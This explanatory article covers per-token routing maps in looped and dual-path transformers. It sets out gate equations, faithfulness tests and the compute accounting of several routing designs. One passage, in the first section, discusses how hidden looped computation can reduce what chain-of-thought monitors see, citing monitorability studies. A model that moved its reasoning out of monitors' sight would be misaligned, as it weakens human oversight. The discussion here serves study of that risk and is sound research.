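# Per-token routing maps in adaptive-compute transformers: how to read them and when to trust them

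## What a routing map shows and what it is asked to prove

A routing map is a grid of numbers, one for each token at each layer, that shows how a language model divided its processing of a text between different internal paths. Only some models have such paths. *Some Tokens Think, Others Remember* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which every layer has two, a small sublayer applied several times in a row and a larger sublayer applied once. A learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate, scales the output of each path for each token. Plotted by layer and token, the gate values seem to show where the model works longest. Judging whether they do requires some background on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

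### Tokens, layers and loss

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of 12 to more than 100 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text into the current one. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. It holds about two thirds of the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

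Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it. Because the updates add up, we can break down a layer's total change by how much came from each component. A routing map shows this kind of breakdown.

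After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position t into a probability for each possible token at position t+1, so the processing at position t serves to predict token t+1. This is easy to forget when reading a map, because each column is labeled with the input token t rather than token t+1.

Position t also produces information that attention can copy to later positions. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked how much of this information is computed for later predictions and how much is a by-product of predicting the next token. They trained models while blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier positions. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, the blocked models had nearly the same error as a model that always outputs zero. On ordinary text, blocking barely hurt small models of GPT-2's size, but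 the harm grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. A column of a routing map therefore mostly, but not entirely, reflects computation for the next token.

Training raises the probability of the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A correct token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30. If the loss on a token rises by one nat, the probability of the correct token has fallen to 37% of what it was.

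Researchers usually measure the compute needed to run a model in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single additions and multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, one forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters uses roughly two billion FLOPs on every token.

### Compute and capacity

That rule ties compute to size, but it doesn't hold for looped transformers, which run the same layers, with the same weights, more than once before producing a prediction. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, an open model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. It has the effective depth of a 44-layer model with the storage needs of a 22-layer one, and running it takes almost twice as much compute as a single pass would.

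Frey and colleagues distinguish compute, the number of operations applied in sequence to a vector, from capacity, the number of parameters available in one step. A second pass through the same weights adds compute but not capacity. If total FLOPs are fixed, looping lowers capacity, because a layer that runs four times can use only about a quarter as many FLOPs per pass as a layer that runs once.

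Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, measured how looping affects both knowledge storage and multi-step computation. They trained small models on invented biographies and estimated how much of the information each had stored. Models with one pass and models with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Looping did help with nested arithmetic modulo 23, which needs few facts and many steps. At the hardest setting, a three-layer model scored 11% when it ran once and 92% when it looped four times. An ordinary model with twelve separate layers, which makes the same number of layer passes as the looped model, scored 35%. Frey and several co-authors found a milder version of this split in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), where looping helped with mathematics but did little for commonsense questions.

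Repetition does help with ordinary text, but less than adding the same number of separate blocks would. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted a formula to 116 training runs and found that a block run r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes through a block therefore help about as much as 1.9 separate blocks, but use as much compute as four. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. They call this a partial gain in capacity. In the stricter sense used by Frey and colleagues, capacity has not changed, and the model just gets more use out of the parameters it has.

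### A small map

Suppose a model has three layers, each with a deep path (the sublayer applied repeatedly) and a wide path (the larger sublayer applied once). The text begins with a word problem about six boxes of seven eggs and continues "6 × 7 = 42". The numbers in this grid are invented. Each is the fraction of a layer's update that came from the deep path, from 0 (all wide) to 1 (all deep).

| | 6 | × | 7 | = | 42 |
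|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Layer 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Token to predict | × | 7 | = | 42 | eggs |

Each column follows one position through the model, and each row compares positions within one layer. The 0.80 in layer 3 stands out. It is under "=", where the model has to produce "42", and it means that four fifths of the update there came from the deep path. In the design of Frey and colleagues, this does not mean that the model ran more loops there, because both paths and all the loops run for every token and the gates only scale the results.

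Readers want such maps because looped models do more of their work without writing it out. Many language models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check that text for errors or misconduct. Extra passes through the layers leave no text behind. Some researchers find this attractive. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, consider looping a natural fit for multi-step reasoning in vectors instead of words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides a measure of how much sequential computation a model can do without passing through readable text. Raschka points out that looping does not by itself suppress the written reasoning, and that a bigger ordinary model would have a similar effect, but a model that loops more may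 need to write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared the looped models of Zhu and colleagues at eight loops and at their default of four. With eight, the written reasoning gave a monitor less useful information in engineering, logic and science tasks, and about as much as with four in three others. The hidden depth of leading commercial models may still be modest. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay prompted by press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses looping, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A routing map would recover a little of what the missing text might have shown, because it shows where the hidden work went, though not what that work was.

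### Faithful or merely plausible

A routing map can look right and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that explains a model's answers by colouring words in the input. When the answer is correct, it colours random content words; when the answer is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. People who use the system make better decisions, because sensible-looking colours go with correct answers, but the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness,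 since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Most readers expect a routing map to show arithmetic as deep and ordinary words as wide, so their agreement with such a map is not evidence that the map is faithful.

Gate values need to be tested for faithfulness even though they are part of the computation and not a commentary produced afterwards. Frey and colleagues call the gate value "a direct read-out of how the trained model chose to allocate" between the two paths. Attention weights are also part of the computation, and researchers took heat-maps of them for built-in explanations until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a claim of "inherent interpretability" has to pass the same tests as any other.

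It is less clear what those tests should be, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process and compare it with the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether seeing an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior on similar inputs, as a faithful one should. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the philosophy of causation, in which explaining a result by some state means making claims about what would happen if that state were different. This standard suits gates well, because a researcher can set a gate to another value and run the model again. But the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still considers how to validate faithfulness an open problem.

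Jacovi and Goldberg thought it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given model or kind of input, than to expect it to be faithful everywhere. An explanation simplifies, so it will always go wrong on some inputs. Whether a routing map is faithful enough depends on which conclusion the reader wants to draw from it.

### Contribution, effect and need

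The most modest conclusion is the contribution claim, which says that the map measures what each path added to the residual stream. The model already computes both updates, so measuring their contributions mostly requires recording them and doing the arithmetic correctly. The raw gates can still be misleading, because a gate of 0.9 on a very small update adds less than a gate of 0.3 on a large one.

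The effect claim is the stronger claim that the allocation changes the output. A path may add a lot to the stream without changing the prediction, for instance because later layers ignore or cancel what it wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase what earlier layers wrote. Recording the updates is therefore not enough to test the effect claim. The test requires a gate override, which replaces the learned gate values in a trained model with chosen ones, to see whether the loss changes.

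Most people who say that a model "thinks longer" about hard tokens mean the need claim, that depth goes to the tokens that benefit from it. The relevant evidence is how much the loss on each prediction falls as the model runs more loops. Overriding a gate is not enough to establish the claim, because training fits the later layers to the gate values they usually receive. An unfamiliar value can therefore make predictions worse even at a token that gains nothing from repeated processing.

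Zhu and colleagues built that comparison into their training. Their models have a gate that controls when to stop looping. In a separate training stage, the gate is trained to continue if the latest loop lowered a token's loss by more than about 0.005, and to stop otherwise. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the model answered 66% of questions correctly at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% when the gate had only ordinary training. The ordinary gate still clearly beat a fixed number of loops. So a gate can learn a good deal about which tokens need more loops without being trained on that comparison, though the extra training improved it. However, a gate that stops looping is a different mechanism from one that mixes two paths.

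The invented grid can show how a map may correctly report how much the deep path contributed at each token without showing which token needed it most. Assume that every number in the grid is accurate, and that someone runs the model first with one loop in the deep path and then with four. The loss on "42", predicted at "=", falls from 0.12 nats to 0.10, while the loss on "7", predicted at "×", falls from 1.90 to 0.70. The model may have stored six times seven as a fact, and one pass is enough to retrieve it. Working out which number should follow "×" means going back to the boxes and the eggs, and the extra passes help much more with that. Yet in layer 3 the deep path supplied 80% of the update at "=" and only 35% at "×", so a reader who assumed that the highest share marked the hardest step would have picked the wrong token. The losses don't prove that the extra loops at "=" were wasted,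 because those loops may have left something in the stream for a later position to use, which the loss on "42" would not measure.

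## How the dual-path block works

The dual-path block replaces an ordinary transformer layer. Frey, Shomali and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 in *A Dual-Path Architecture for Scaling Compute and Capacity in LLMs*. It grew out of the group's earlier looped model, described in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, which was stronger on mathematics than on commonsense. With up to three loops in each of its 12 layers, that model answered 50.1% of commonsense questions correctly, compared with 52.3% for an ordinary 36-layer model that used about as much compute. The group attributed the gap to the looped model's limited storage capacity.

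The first remedy was to add memory banks, which are learned tables of vectors that each layer can search. The best version raised the commonsense score to 51.1%. The dual-path block instead supplies the missing capacity by putting a sublayer with a large feed-forward network next to the looped one.

### One layer, step by step

Both paths start from the same vector x, the residual stream at one token position as it enters the layer. Each path has its own attention and its own feed-forward network.

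The deep path applies its sublayer, written f below, K times in a row with the same weights:

h₀ = x

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + sₖ · f(hₖ₋₁), for k = 1, 2, …, K

Each step has its own learned gain, sₖ, which sets how strongly that loop changes the vector. In the group's earlier model, every gain began at about 0.0009, so an untrained loop left the vector almost unchanged. The model then learned gradually how much each loop should do, which kept training stable.

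The path then has K intermediate results, h₁ to h_K, and blends them into one:

h_deep = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + q_K h_K

The stop weights qₖ also come from the earlier model, which adapted them from a 2021 method called PonderNet. After each loop, a small router there looks at the current vector and the number of the loop, and produces a probability pₖ of stopping. The weight on loop k is the probability of getting past all the earlier loops and stopping at exactly that one:

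qₖ = pₖ · (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₖ₋₁)

Suppose the four stopping probabilities for a token are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first loop gets a weight of 0.2, the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the third 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the fourth the remaining 0.2. All four loops run whatever the probabilities are, so the word "stopping" is misleading. The weights only determine how much of each result goes into the average.

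PonderNet-style training can include a penalty that raises the loss when the model puts weight on later loops. The group left this penalty out of most of its earlier experiments, so any preference for few or many loops in those experiments came from next-token prediction alone.

The wide path is simpler. It applies one sublayer, F, once:

h_wide = x + F(x)

Two gates combine the results. Each is a linear function of x, that is, a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passed through a sigmoid. This is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The layer's output is

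y = g_d · h_deep + g_w · h_wide

where g_d is the gate on the deep path and g_w the gate on the wide path. The gates are independent, so they don't have to add up to 1. Both can be high for the same token and both can be low. They also depend only on x, so the layer sets them without using the results of either path.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one entry of the vector starts at 1.0 and the four loops take it to 1.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6. With the stop weights above, the deep path's result is 1.48. If the wide path produces 0.7, and the gates are 0.6 for deep and 0.5 for wide, the output is 0.6 × 1.48 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.238. The deep path raises the entry and the wide path lowers it, while the gates set how much each result contributes to the output.

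The sigmoid also caps each gate at 1, so a gate can pass on a path's result in full or shrink it, but can't amplify it. To contribute more, the path itself must produce a larger update. Each path's result contains x, so the layer multiplies the incoming stream by the sum of the two gates. This sum, the stream gain, can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. If both of a token's gates were 1, the layer would double its incoming stream. Over all 16 layers of the trained models, this would scale the original vector by a factor of 65,536, and there is no reason to expect a trained model to handle that.

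None of these numbers changes how much computation the model does, because both paths and all K loops run for every token, even when a gate is close to zero. Setting the gates takes about 3,000 FLOPs per token in each layer, out of roughly 80 million in the smaller models.

### Training and controls

Frey and colleagues trained all their models with 16 layers, a vector width of 768 and 12 attention heads, on 38 billion tokens of text in sequences of 4,096. They set two compute budgets, 80 million and 160 million FLOPs per token in each layer. Within each budget they trained 13 models:

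- one wide-only model, which applies a single large sublayer once in every layer;
- three loop-only models, with K of 2, 3 and 4;
- nine dual-path models, which combine the same three values of K with three ways of splitting the budget, giving the deep path 25%, 50% or 75% of it.

The widths of the feed-forward networks were adjusted to keep the budget fixed. At the 80M budget with an even split, the deep path's network is 4,864 wide with two loops and 1,600 wide with four, while the wide path's network stays at 11,392.

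The wide path is not always the wider one. With 75% of the budget and two loops, the deep path has a feed-forward width of 8,128, against 4,864 for the wide path. With three loops, the widths are equal. A routing map from either model would not show a choice between a small network applied repeatedly and a large one applied once.

Parameter counts still vary. The wide-only model has 719 million parameters at the lower budget, the loop-only models have 238 to 398 million, and the dual-path models fall in between.

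### Scores against the controls

The table compares a strong dual-path model at each budget with the wide-only model and the two-loop control, the best loop-only model on most measures. Scores on C4 (web text), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and the set of easier math problems are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The commonsense score is the mean accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, and GSM8K is a collection of school math word problems.

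| | Parameters | C4 | WikiText-103 | Commonsense | GSM8K | Easier math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80M budget** | | | | | | |
| Wide-only | 719M | 1.037 | 0.946 | 52.0% | 7.9% | 0.526 |
| Loop-only, K=2 | 398M | 1.051 | 0.961 | 50.4% | 7.2% | 0.537 |
| Dual-path, 50% deep, K=4 | 483M | 1.036 | 0.939 | 52.6% | 9.0% | 0.520 |
| **160M budget** | | | | | | |
| Wide-only | 1,361M | 1.018 | 0.922 | 53.8% | 12.5% | 0.508 |
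| Loop-only, K=2 | 719M | 1.027 | 0.931 | 53.0% | 10.4% | 0.509 |
| Dual-path, 25% deep, K=4 | 1,125M | 1.013 | 0.911 | 54.2% | 12.5% | 0.507 |

Both dual-path models match or beat the wide-only model in every column, with 33% fewer parameters at the lower budget and 17% fewer at the higher one. Looping alone does badly under a fixed budget. At 80M, going from two loops to four worsens the C4 score from 1.051 to 1.078.

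Most of the margins are small. The GSM8K scores are all whole multiples of 1/1,024, which suggests a test of 1,024 problems. If so, the gap between 7.9% and 9.0% is 11 problems, about what chance alone could produce. The half-point difference on the commonsense average is also within sampling error. Comparing the best of nine dual-path models with a single wide-only model also favors the dual-path design. This selection effect matters less at the 80M budget, where seven of the nine beat the wide-only model on commonsense and eight on GSM8K. At 160M, only two of the nine beat it on either. The language modeling gains are more consistent, with eight of the nine ahead on WikiText-103 and six on C4.

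The dual-path model's advantage over plain looping doesn't come simply from having more parameters. At the 80M budget, the dual-path model with three loops and 75% of compute in the deep path has 398 million parameters, the same as the two-loop control. It does better on all five measures, including 51.9% against 50.4% on commonsense. In the same pairing at 160M, both models have 719 million parameters, and the dual-path model again does better on everything except the easier math, where the two are nearly equal.

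Frey and colleagues tested only one depth, so it is unknown whether the benefit over the wide-only design carries over to deeper models. It might shrink, since a model with more separate layers already processes each vector in more steps, which could leave less for loops to add. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's research lab, reports a result that is consistent with this. In looped models with 300 million parameters, including some with small weight adjustments for each loop, doubling the number of separate layers gave better predictions for about the same training compute. These experiments did not include dual-path layers, so the scores above support the design only for fairly shallow models.

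### The paths also differ in how often they attend

The deep and wide paths differ in the number of steps and the size of the feed-forward network, as their names suggest, but also in how often they run attention. Each loop of the deep path runs attention again, so with K=4 the deep path runs it four times and the wide path once.

Attention compute differs across Frey and colleagues' models, although they describe it as "identical" because all the models have the same width and number of heads. By their own formulas, a wide-only layer runs one attention pass, a loop-only layer runs K and a dual-path layer runs K + 1. The total compute budget stays fixed only because the feed-forward networks shrink to compensate.

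Attention's share of the compute can be calculated from the formulas and the paper's table of widths. One attention pass uses 8d² FLOPs per token, where d is the vector width, or 4.7 million when d = 768. A feed-forward network uses 6 · d · h, where h is its effective width. This is about two thirds of the configured width, rounded up to a multiple of 64.

At the 80M budget with an even split and four loops, the deep feed-forward network's configured width of 1,600 gives an effective width of 1,088 and uses 5.0 million FLOPs per pass. Attention uses another 4.7 million, or about 48% of the 9.7 million total for each deep pass. At the 25% split, the deep path has 20 million FLOPs for four passes, or 5 million each. Attention still uses 4.7 million, about 94% of each pass, leaving enough for a feed-forward network with a width of only 64.

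The same calculation for all the four-loop models gives these shares:

| Budget and deep path's part of it | Deep feed-forward width | Attention in each deep pass | Wide feed-forward width | Attention in the wide pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80M, 25% | 64 | 94% | 17,920 | 8% |
| 80M, 50% | 1,600 | 48% | 11,392 | 12% |
| 80M, 75% | 3,264 | 32% | 4,864 | 24% |
| 160M, 25% | 1,600 | 48% | 37,440 | 4% |
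| 160M, 50% | 4,864 | 24% | 24,448 | 6% |
| 160M, 75% | 8,128 | 16% | 11,392 | 12% |

The imbalance is smallest when the budget is large and most of it goes to the deep path. In the 160M model that did well against the controls, attention accounts for about half of each deep pass but only 4% of the wide pass.

These shares are probably too low because the formulas count only attention's projections, the matrix multiplications that prepare a vector for comparison with others and turn the result into an update. They omit the comparison itself, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Schwethelm and colleagues put the comparison at 12hqT FLOPs per token in training, where h is the number of heads, q the size of each head and T the sequence length. A forward pass takes a third of that. In their study, every model of a given width had the same value for this term, so it didn't affect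 comparisons between designs. The number of attention passes differs in the dual-path study, so there the term can affect the comparison.

With sequences of 4,096 tokens, the missing part is 12.6 million FLOPs per attention pass, well over twice the FLOPs of the projections. Including it, a four-loop dual-path layer with an even split uses about 142 million FLOPs per token and a wide-only layer about 93 million, although both count as 80M models. These figures assume that every token attends to all 4,096 positions. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier positions, about half as many on average. With the missing part halved, the dual-path layer still uses 27% more compute than the wide-only one.

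Some of the dual-path model's lead could therefore come from compute that the budget doesn't count. That compute can't explain the whole lead, because the four-loop control also makes four attention passes and has the worst C4 score of all 13 models. The reported times don't show that the extra passes made training longer. The wide-only model took 17.6 hours, and the four-loop dual-path model with an even split took 16.5. But times on a shared cluster vary for other reasons, and those in the study ranged from 12.8 to 21.4 hours with no consistent relation to the number of loops.

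Repeated attention matters when reading a routing map because it can move information between positions, which a repeated feed-forward network can't do. Take the text "Ben has seven eggs. Anna has twice as many as Ben." In one attention pass, the position after "Anna has" can copy information from "Ben", but only what the vector at "Ben" contains then. A second pass can also copy what that vector gathered from other positions during the first. Four passes let information travel through several positions within one layer, while the wide path allows a single step. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli and colleagues in which a model needed more loops to reach the right endpoint of longer chains of facts. We would expect this if each loop followed one link, but the result doesn't show how much attention and the feed-forward network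 each contribute.

Ekbote and colleagues compare repeating a whole block with repeating only its attention, only its feed-forward network, or first one and then the other. The last design deteriorated sharply as the number of loops grew, while repeating the full stack of layers, or a block of middle layers, held up over a wider range. The effect of adding loops can thus depend heavily on what the loops contain and the order in which they run.

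By this classification, the deep path repeats a whole block within each layer. At the 80M budget with a 25% split and four loops, however, its feed-forward network is so narrow that the path comes close to repeating attention alone. The controls of Frey and colleagues don't separate the effect of repeating attention from that of repeating the whole block, because every loop repeats both attention and the feed-forward network. A high deep gate at a token may mean that its vector benefits from more processing steps, or that there is more information to gather from the rest of the text. A low gate may mean that the token needs few steps, or that it needs the wide path's much larger feed-forward network, whose effective width is seven times that of the deep path's in the 80M model with an even split and four loops.

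## Establish what the router decides, and whether that is a choice of depth

The gates of the dual-path block change how much each path contributes, but not how much computation the layer does. Other designs do run fewer layers or loops for some tokens, and a plot of their decisions can look much the same. Four questions help to work out what such a plot records:

- Does the decision change which operations run, or only how much weight their results get?
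- Does it depend on the surrounding text, or only on the token itself?
- Does the router make it before, during or after the extra processing?
- Does training determine the total amount of depth, or does a person set it?

A reader can answer most of this from a model's equations, before running any experiment.

### Skipped operations and scaled results

In 2016, before transformers were introduced, Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, which lets a recurrent network vary the number of steps it spends on each element of a sequence. After each step the network produces a halting probability, and it moves on to the next element once the running total gets close to 1. The output is an average of the states from each step, weighted by those probabilities, so the method both stops computation and reweights results. A penalty on the number of steps discourages the network from always using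 as many as it can. The Universal Transformer later applied the method to a repeated transformer layer, with a separate halting decision at each position. The stop weights of the dual-path block derive from this work through PonderNet, but they only average states and don't stop computation.

Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on an ordinary stack of separate layers. A router scores the tokens before a layer, a fixed number of top scorers go through it, and the rest bypass it with their vectors unchanged. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, applied the same kind of selection to a looped model. In the version they call expert-choice routing, the router gives each token a score g before each loop, and a token that makes the cut gets the update

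new vector = old vector + g · f(old vector)

where f is the shared stack of layers. A token that misses the cut keeps its old vector and drops out of all later loops. The score also scales the update, so a plot of loop counts leaves out part of the decision. Two tokens can both run three loops and get updates of very different weight.

Token-selective attention (TSA) scales layer updates during training and skips operations only when the trained model runs in a sparse mode. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (Mohammed, 2026) adds small routers between the layers of an ordinary transformer. Each router computes a halting probability p for every token and multiplies the next layer's updates by 1 − p. During training, every layer runs for every token, as in the dual-path block. In the sparse mode, tokens with p above 0.5 skip the feed-forward network. Attention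 still runs for these tokens because other positions may attend to them, but the model discards the attention update for the tokens themselves.

Mohammed reports savings in "token-layer operations", a measure based on the average of 1 − p rather than a count of skipped operations. If p were 0.27 for every token in a six-layer model, the measure would show a 22% saving, although no token would cross the threshold and skip anything. Mohammed reports a 22.8% saving for a model trained on Shakespeare, but at that setting the sparse mode ran only about 2% faster than an ordinary transformer.

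Skipping also affects what other tokens can read. Attention compares a vector at one position with "keys" from earlier positions and copies the matching "values". A token that leaves the loop early produces no keys or values for later loops. In the looped model in *T-LoopFormer* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a token in its third loop can therefore attend only to tokens that also reached a third loop. If "seven" gets two loops in the text about Ben's seven eggs, a later position can read from it during its own first two loops but not after that. Bae and colleagues tried both this arrangement and one that keeps every token's first-loop keys and values available throughout.

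A low count in a T-LoopFormer map thus means that the token got less processing and that later positions had less access to it. The dual-path block has no such gaps because every token goes through every loop.

### How much context reaches the router

A routing decision can respond only to text that has already influenced the router's input. This is why TSA always runs its first layer and starts routing only after it. Before that layer, the vector is just the token's learned embedding, which, as Mohammed notes, carries no information about context. Attention in the first layer adds information from earlier positions.

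T-LoopFormer has no such first step. Its router works from each token's initial state, which Yu and colleagues call the "hidden state". This is the sum of one learned vector for the token and one for its position. The router converts this sum into a probability for each possible number of loops, and the token runs loop i if the probabilities of needing i or more loops add up to over one half. For example, if the probabilities for one, two, three and four loops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the chance of needing at least three is 0.6 and the chance of needing four is 0.2, so the token runs three loops.

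No attention has run by then, so the decision can't depend on context. If "=" is the fourth token in both "6 × 7 =" and "2 + 2 =", it gets the same number of loops in each. For a given maximum number of loops, a lookup table indexed by token and position could replace the router without changing any output. Yu and colleagues list as a potential limitation that the model does not recompute the count while looping, which may constrain its understanding of context. Their equations imply the stronger limitation that context can't affect the count at all.

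The model still predicts text well. With a shared stack of three layers and up to eight loops, T-LoopFormer reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 20.13 on educational web text. LoopFormer, a similar model that gives every token the same number of loops, reached 21.96. Removing the router from T-LoopFormer raised its perplexity by 2.12, or about 0.10 nats per token. Since this router can't respond to context, better predictions are poor evidence that a router does. These comparisons also don't show that the router's particular assignments matter. Testing that would take a control with random or fixed assignments.

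Bae and colleagues also built a version, called token-choice routing, that assigns each token its number of loops once. Despite the names, the router decides in both versions. In their preferred layout, the first layer is outside the loop and the router reads its output, so one round of attention has already run. That could be enough to distinguish "bank" after "river" from "bank" after "savings", but probably not to recognize that a problem needs several steps.

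Expert-choice routing ranks the tokens of a sequence against each other, so during training a token's depth can depend on tokens that come after it. Those later tokens don't exist yet when the model is generating text. Bae and colleagues therefore needed an auxiliary router or an extra loss term so that the model could learn to predict which tokens the ranking would have selected. A map of the rankings from training may differ from a map of the decisions the model makes during generation.

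Mohammed's point about bare embeddings also applies to the dual-path model, which computes its first-layer gates from the embedding itself. The first row of gate values therefore depends only on the token, and on its position if the embedding encodes position, not on the preceding text. From the second layer on, the gates can depend on context. The stop weights can depend on context even in the first layer, because the model computes them after the deep path's attention.

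### Before, during or after

T-LoopFormer and token-choice routing set the number of loops before the first one runs, so the count is a prediction that nothing computed during the loops can change. An expert-choice router selects tokens again before each loop, using the results of earlier loops, but it can't bring back a token that has dropped out. TSA's routers also use intermediate results, but a token that skips one layer can take part in the next.

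Two other looped models make the decision after each loop. Ouro, the model family of Zhu and colleagues, has a learned gate that takes the token's vector after every loop and outputs a probability of exiting. The token stops when the accumulated probability passes a threshold. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues presented in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), has no gate. Its exit rule compares the next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before, and stops if they have barely changed. Huginn was trained without this rule, using randomly drawn loop counts with an average of 32. The rule detects only whether a prediction has settled, and a settled prediction can still be wrong.

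The dual-path gates come last in the layer's equation but depend only on the layer's input x, so a high deep gate can't result from anything the deep path computed in that layer. It can result from computation in earlier layers, since the input to layer 9, for example, contains the results of layers 1 to 8, including all their loops. The stop weights do depend on the loops within a layer.

### Who sets the amount of depth

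In Mixture-of-Depths and expert-choice routing, the designer fixes the total compute, and training determines only which tokens get it. With a maximum of three loops, Bae and colleagues let all tokens through the first loop, two thirds through the second and one third through the third, so every text averages two loops per token. During training, such a map can't show that a mathematical proof takes more depth than a nursery rhyme, because both get the same average. Token-choice routing doesn't fix the total, but it usually needs a balancing method that pushes the router toward using each depth equally often.

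In T-LoopFormer, the user sets the maximum number of loops, and the router sets how many each token uses within that limit. With a maximum of eight, tokens averaged 3.69 loops, and most used four or fewer. This spread shows that the router assigns different numbers of loops to different tokens. Yu and colleagues also take it as evidence that the tokens need different numbers, which it does not show.

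The Huginn and Ouro rules depend on a threshold that the person running the model can change. A stricter threshold raises loop counts across the map, even if the text and weights stay the same. Comparing tokens at one setting can still be informative, but the absolute number of loops depends on the setting as well as the model.

TSA learns how much total processing to do, subject to an adjustable penalty on depth. Mohammed's central finding is that the router learned to save 20.4% of token-layer operations from the prediction loss alone, without the penalty. This is less impressive given that Mohammed initialized the routers with a bias that puts every halting probability near 0.27. By the paper's own formula, an untrained six-layer model would already save about 22%. Training without the penalty hardly changed the average amount of processing and, if anything, increased it.

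The routers did learn something in other experiments. The saving rose to 54.9% on a task that only required copying a sequence and fell to 13.9% on Wikipedia text, with a very small penalty in both cases. These models had at most about 6 million parameters, and each token in the language experiments was a single character. It is therefore unclear how far the results carry over to larger models.

In the dual-path model, the designers fix the compute and training sets only the weights.

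| Design | Changes which operations run? | Context in the decision | When | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time | Yes, and averages the results | Yes | After each step | Training, with a penalty |
| Mixture-of-Depths | Yes | Yes, including later tokens in training | Before each routed layer | Designer |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, expert-choice | Yes, and scales the updates | Yes, including later tokens in training | Before each loop | Designer |
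| Mixture-of-Recursions, token-choice | Yes, and scales the updates | One layer's worth | Once, before the loops | Mostly designer, through balancing |
| TSA | Only in sparse mode | Yes | Before each layer except the first | Training, with an adjustable penalty |
| T-LoopFormer | Yes | None | Once, before the loops | Training, up to the user's maximum |
| Huginn exit rule | Yes | Yes | After each loop | User's threshold |
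| Ouro exit gate | Yes | Yes | After each loop | Training and user's threshold |
| Dual-path gates | No | Yes, except in layer 1 | Before both paths | Compute: designer; weights: training |
| Dual-path stop weights | No | Yes | As the loops run | Compute: designer; weights: training |

### What "choosing its own depth" can mean

Papers often describe the token or the model as determining its own depth. In T-LoopFormer this amounts to a lookup, because the token and its position fix the number of loops. Token-choice routing predicts depth from a small amount of context. In Ouro, the output of each loop affects whether the gate allows another.

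Two thought experiments distinguish these cases. The first replaces the text before a token but keeps the token and its position the same. If the number of loops can't change, the decision is a lookup. If it can, the second experiment keeps the text the same and alters the token's vector partway through the loops. If the number can't change in response, the decision is a forecast.

Even if the equations give a router full access to context, it may learn to use little of it. In a Shakespeare passage that Mohammed plotted, the later routers turned down spaces and punctuation more than letters in the middle of words. A lookup table of characters, with no access to context, could produce much of that pattern. Mohammed leaves a quantitative analysis by token type to future work.

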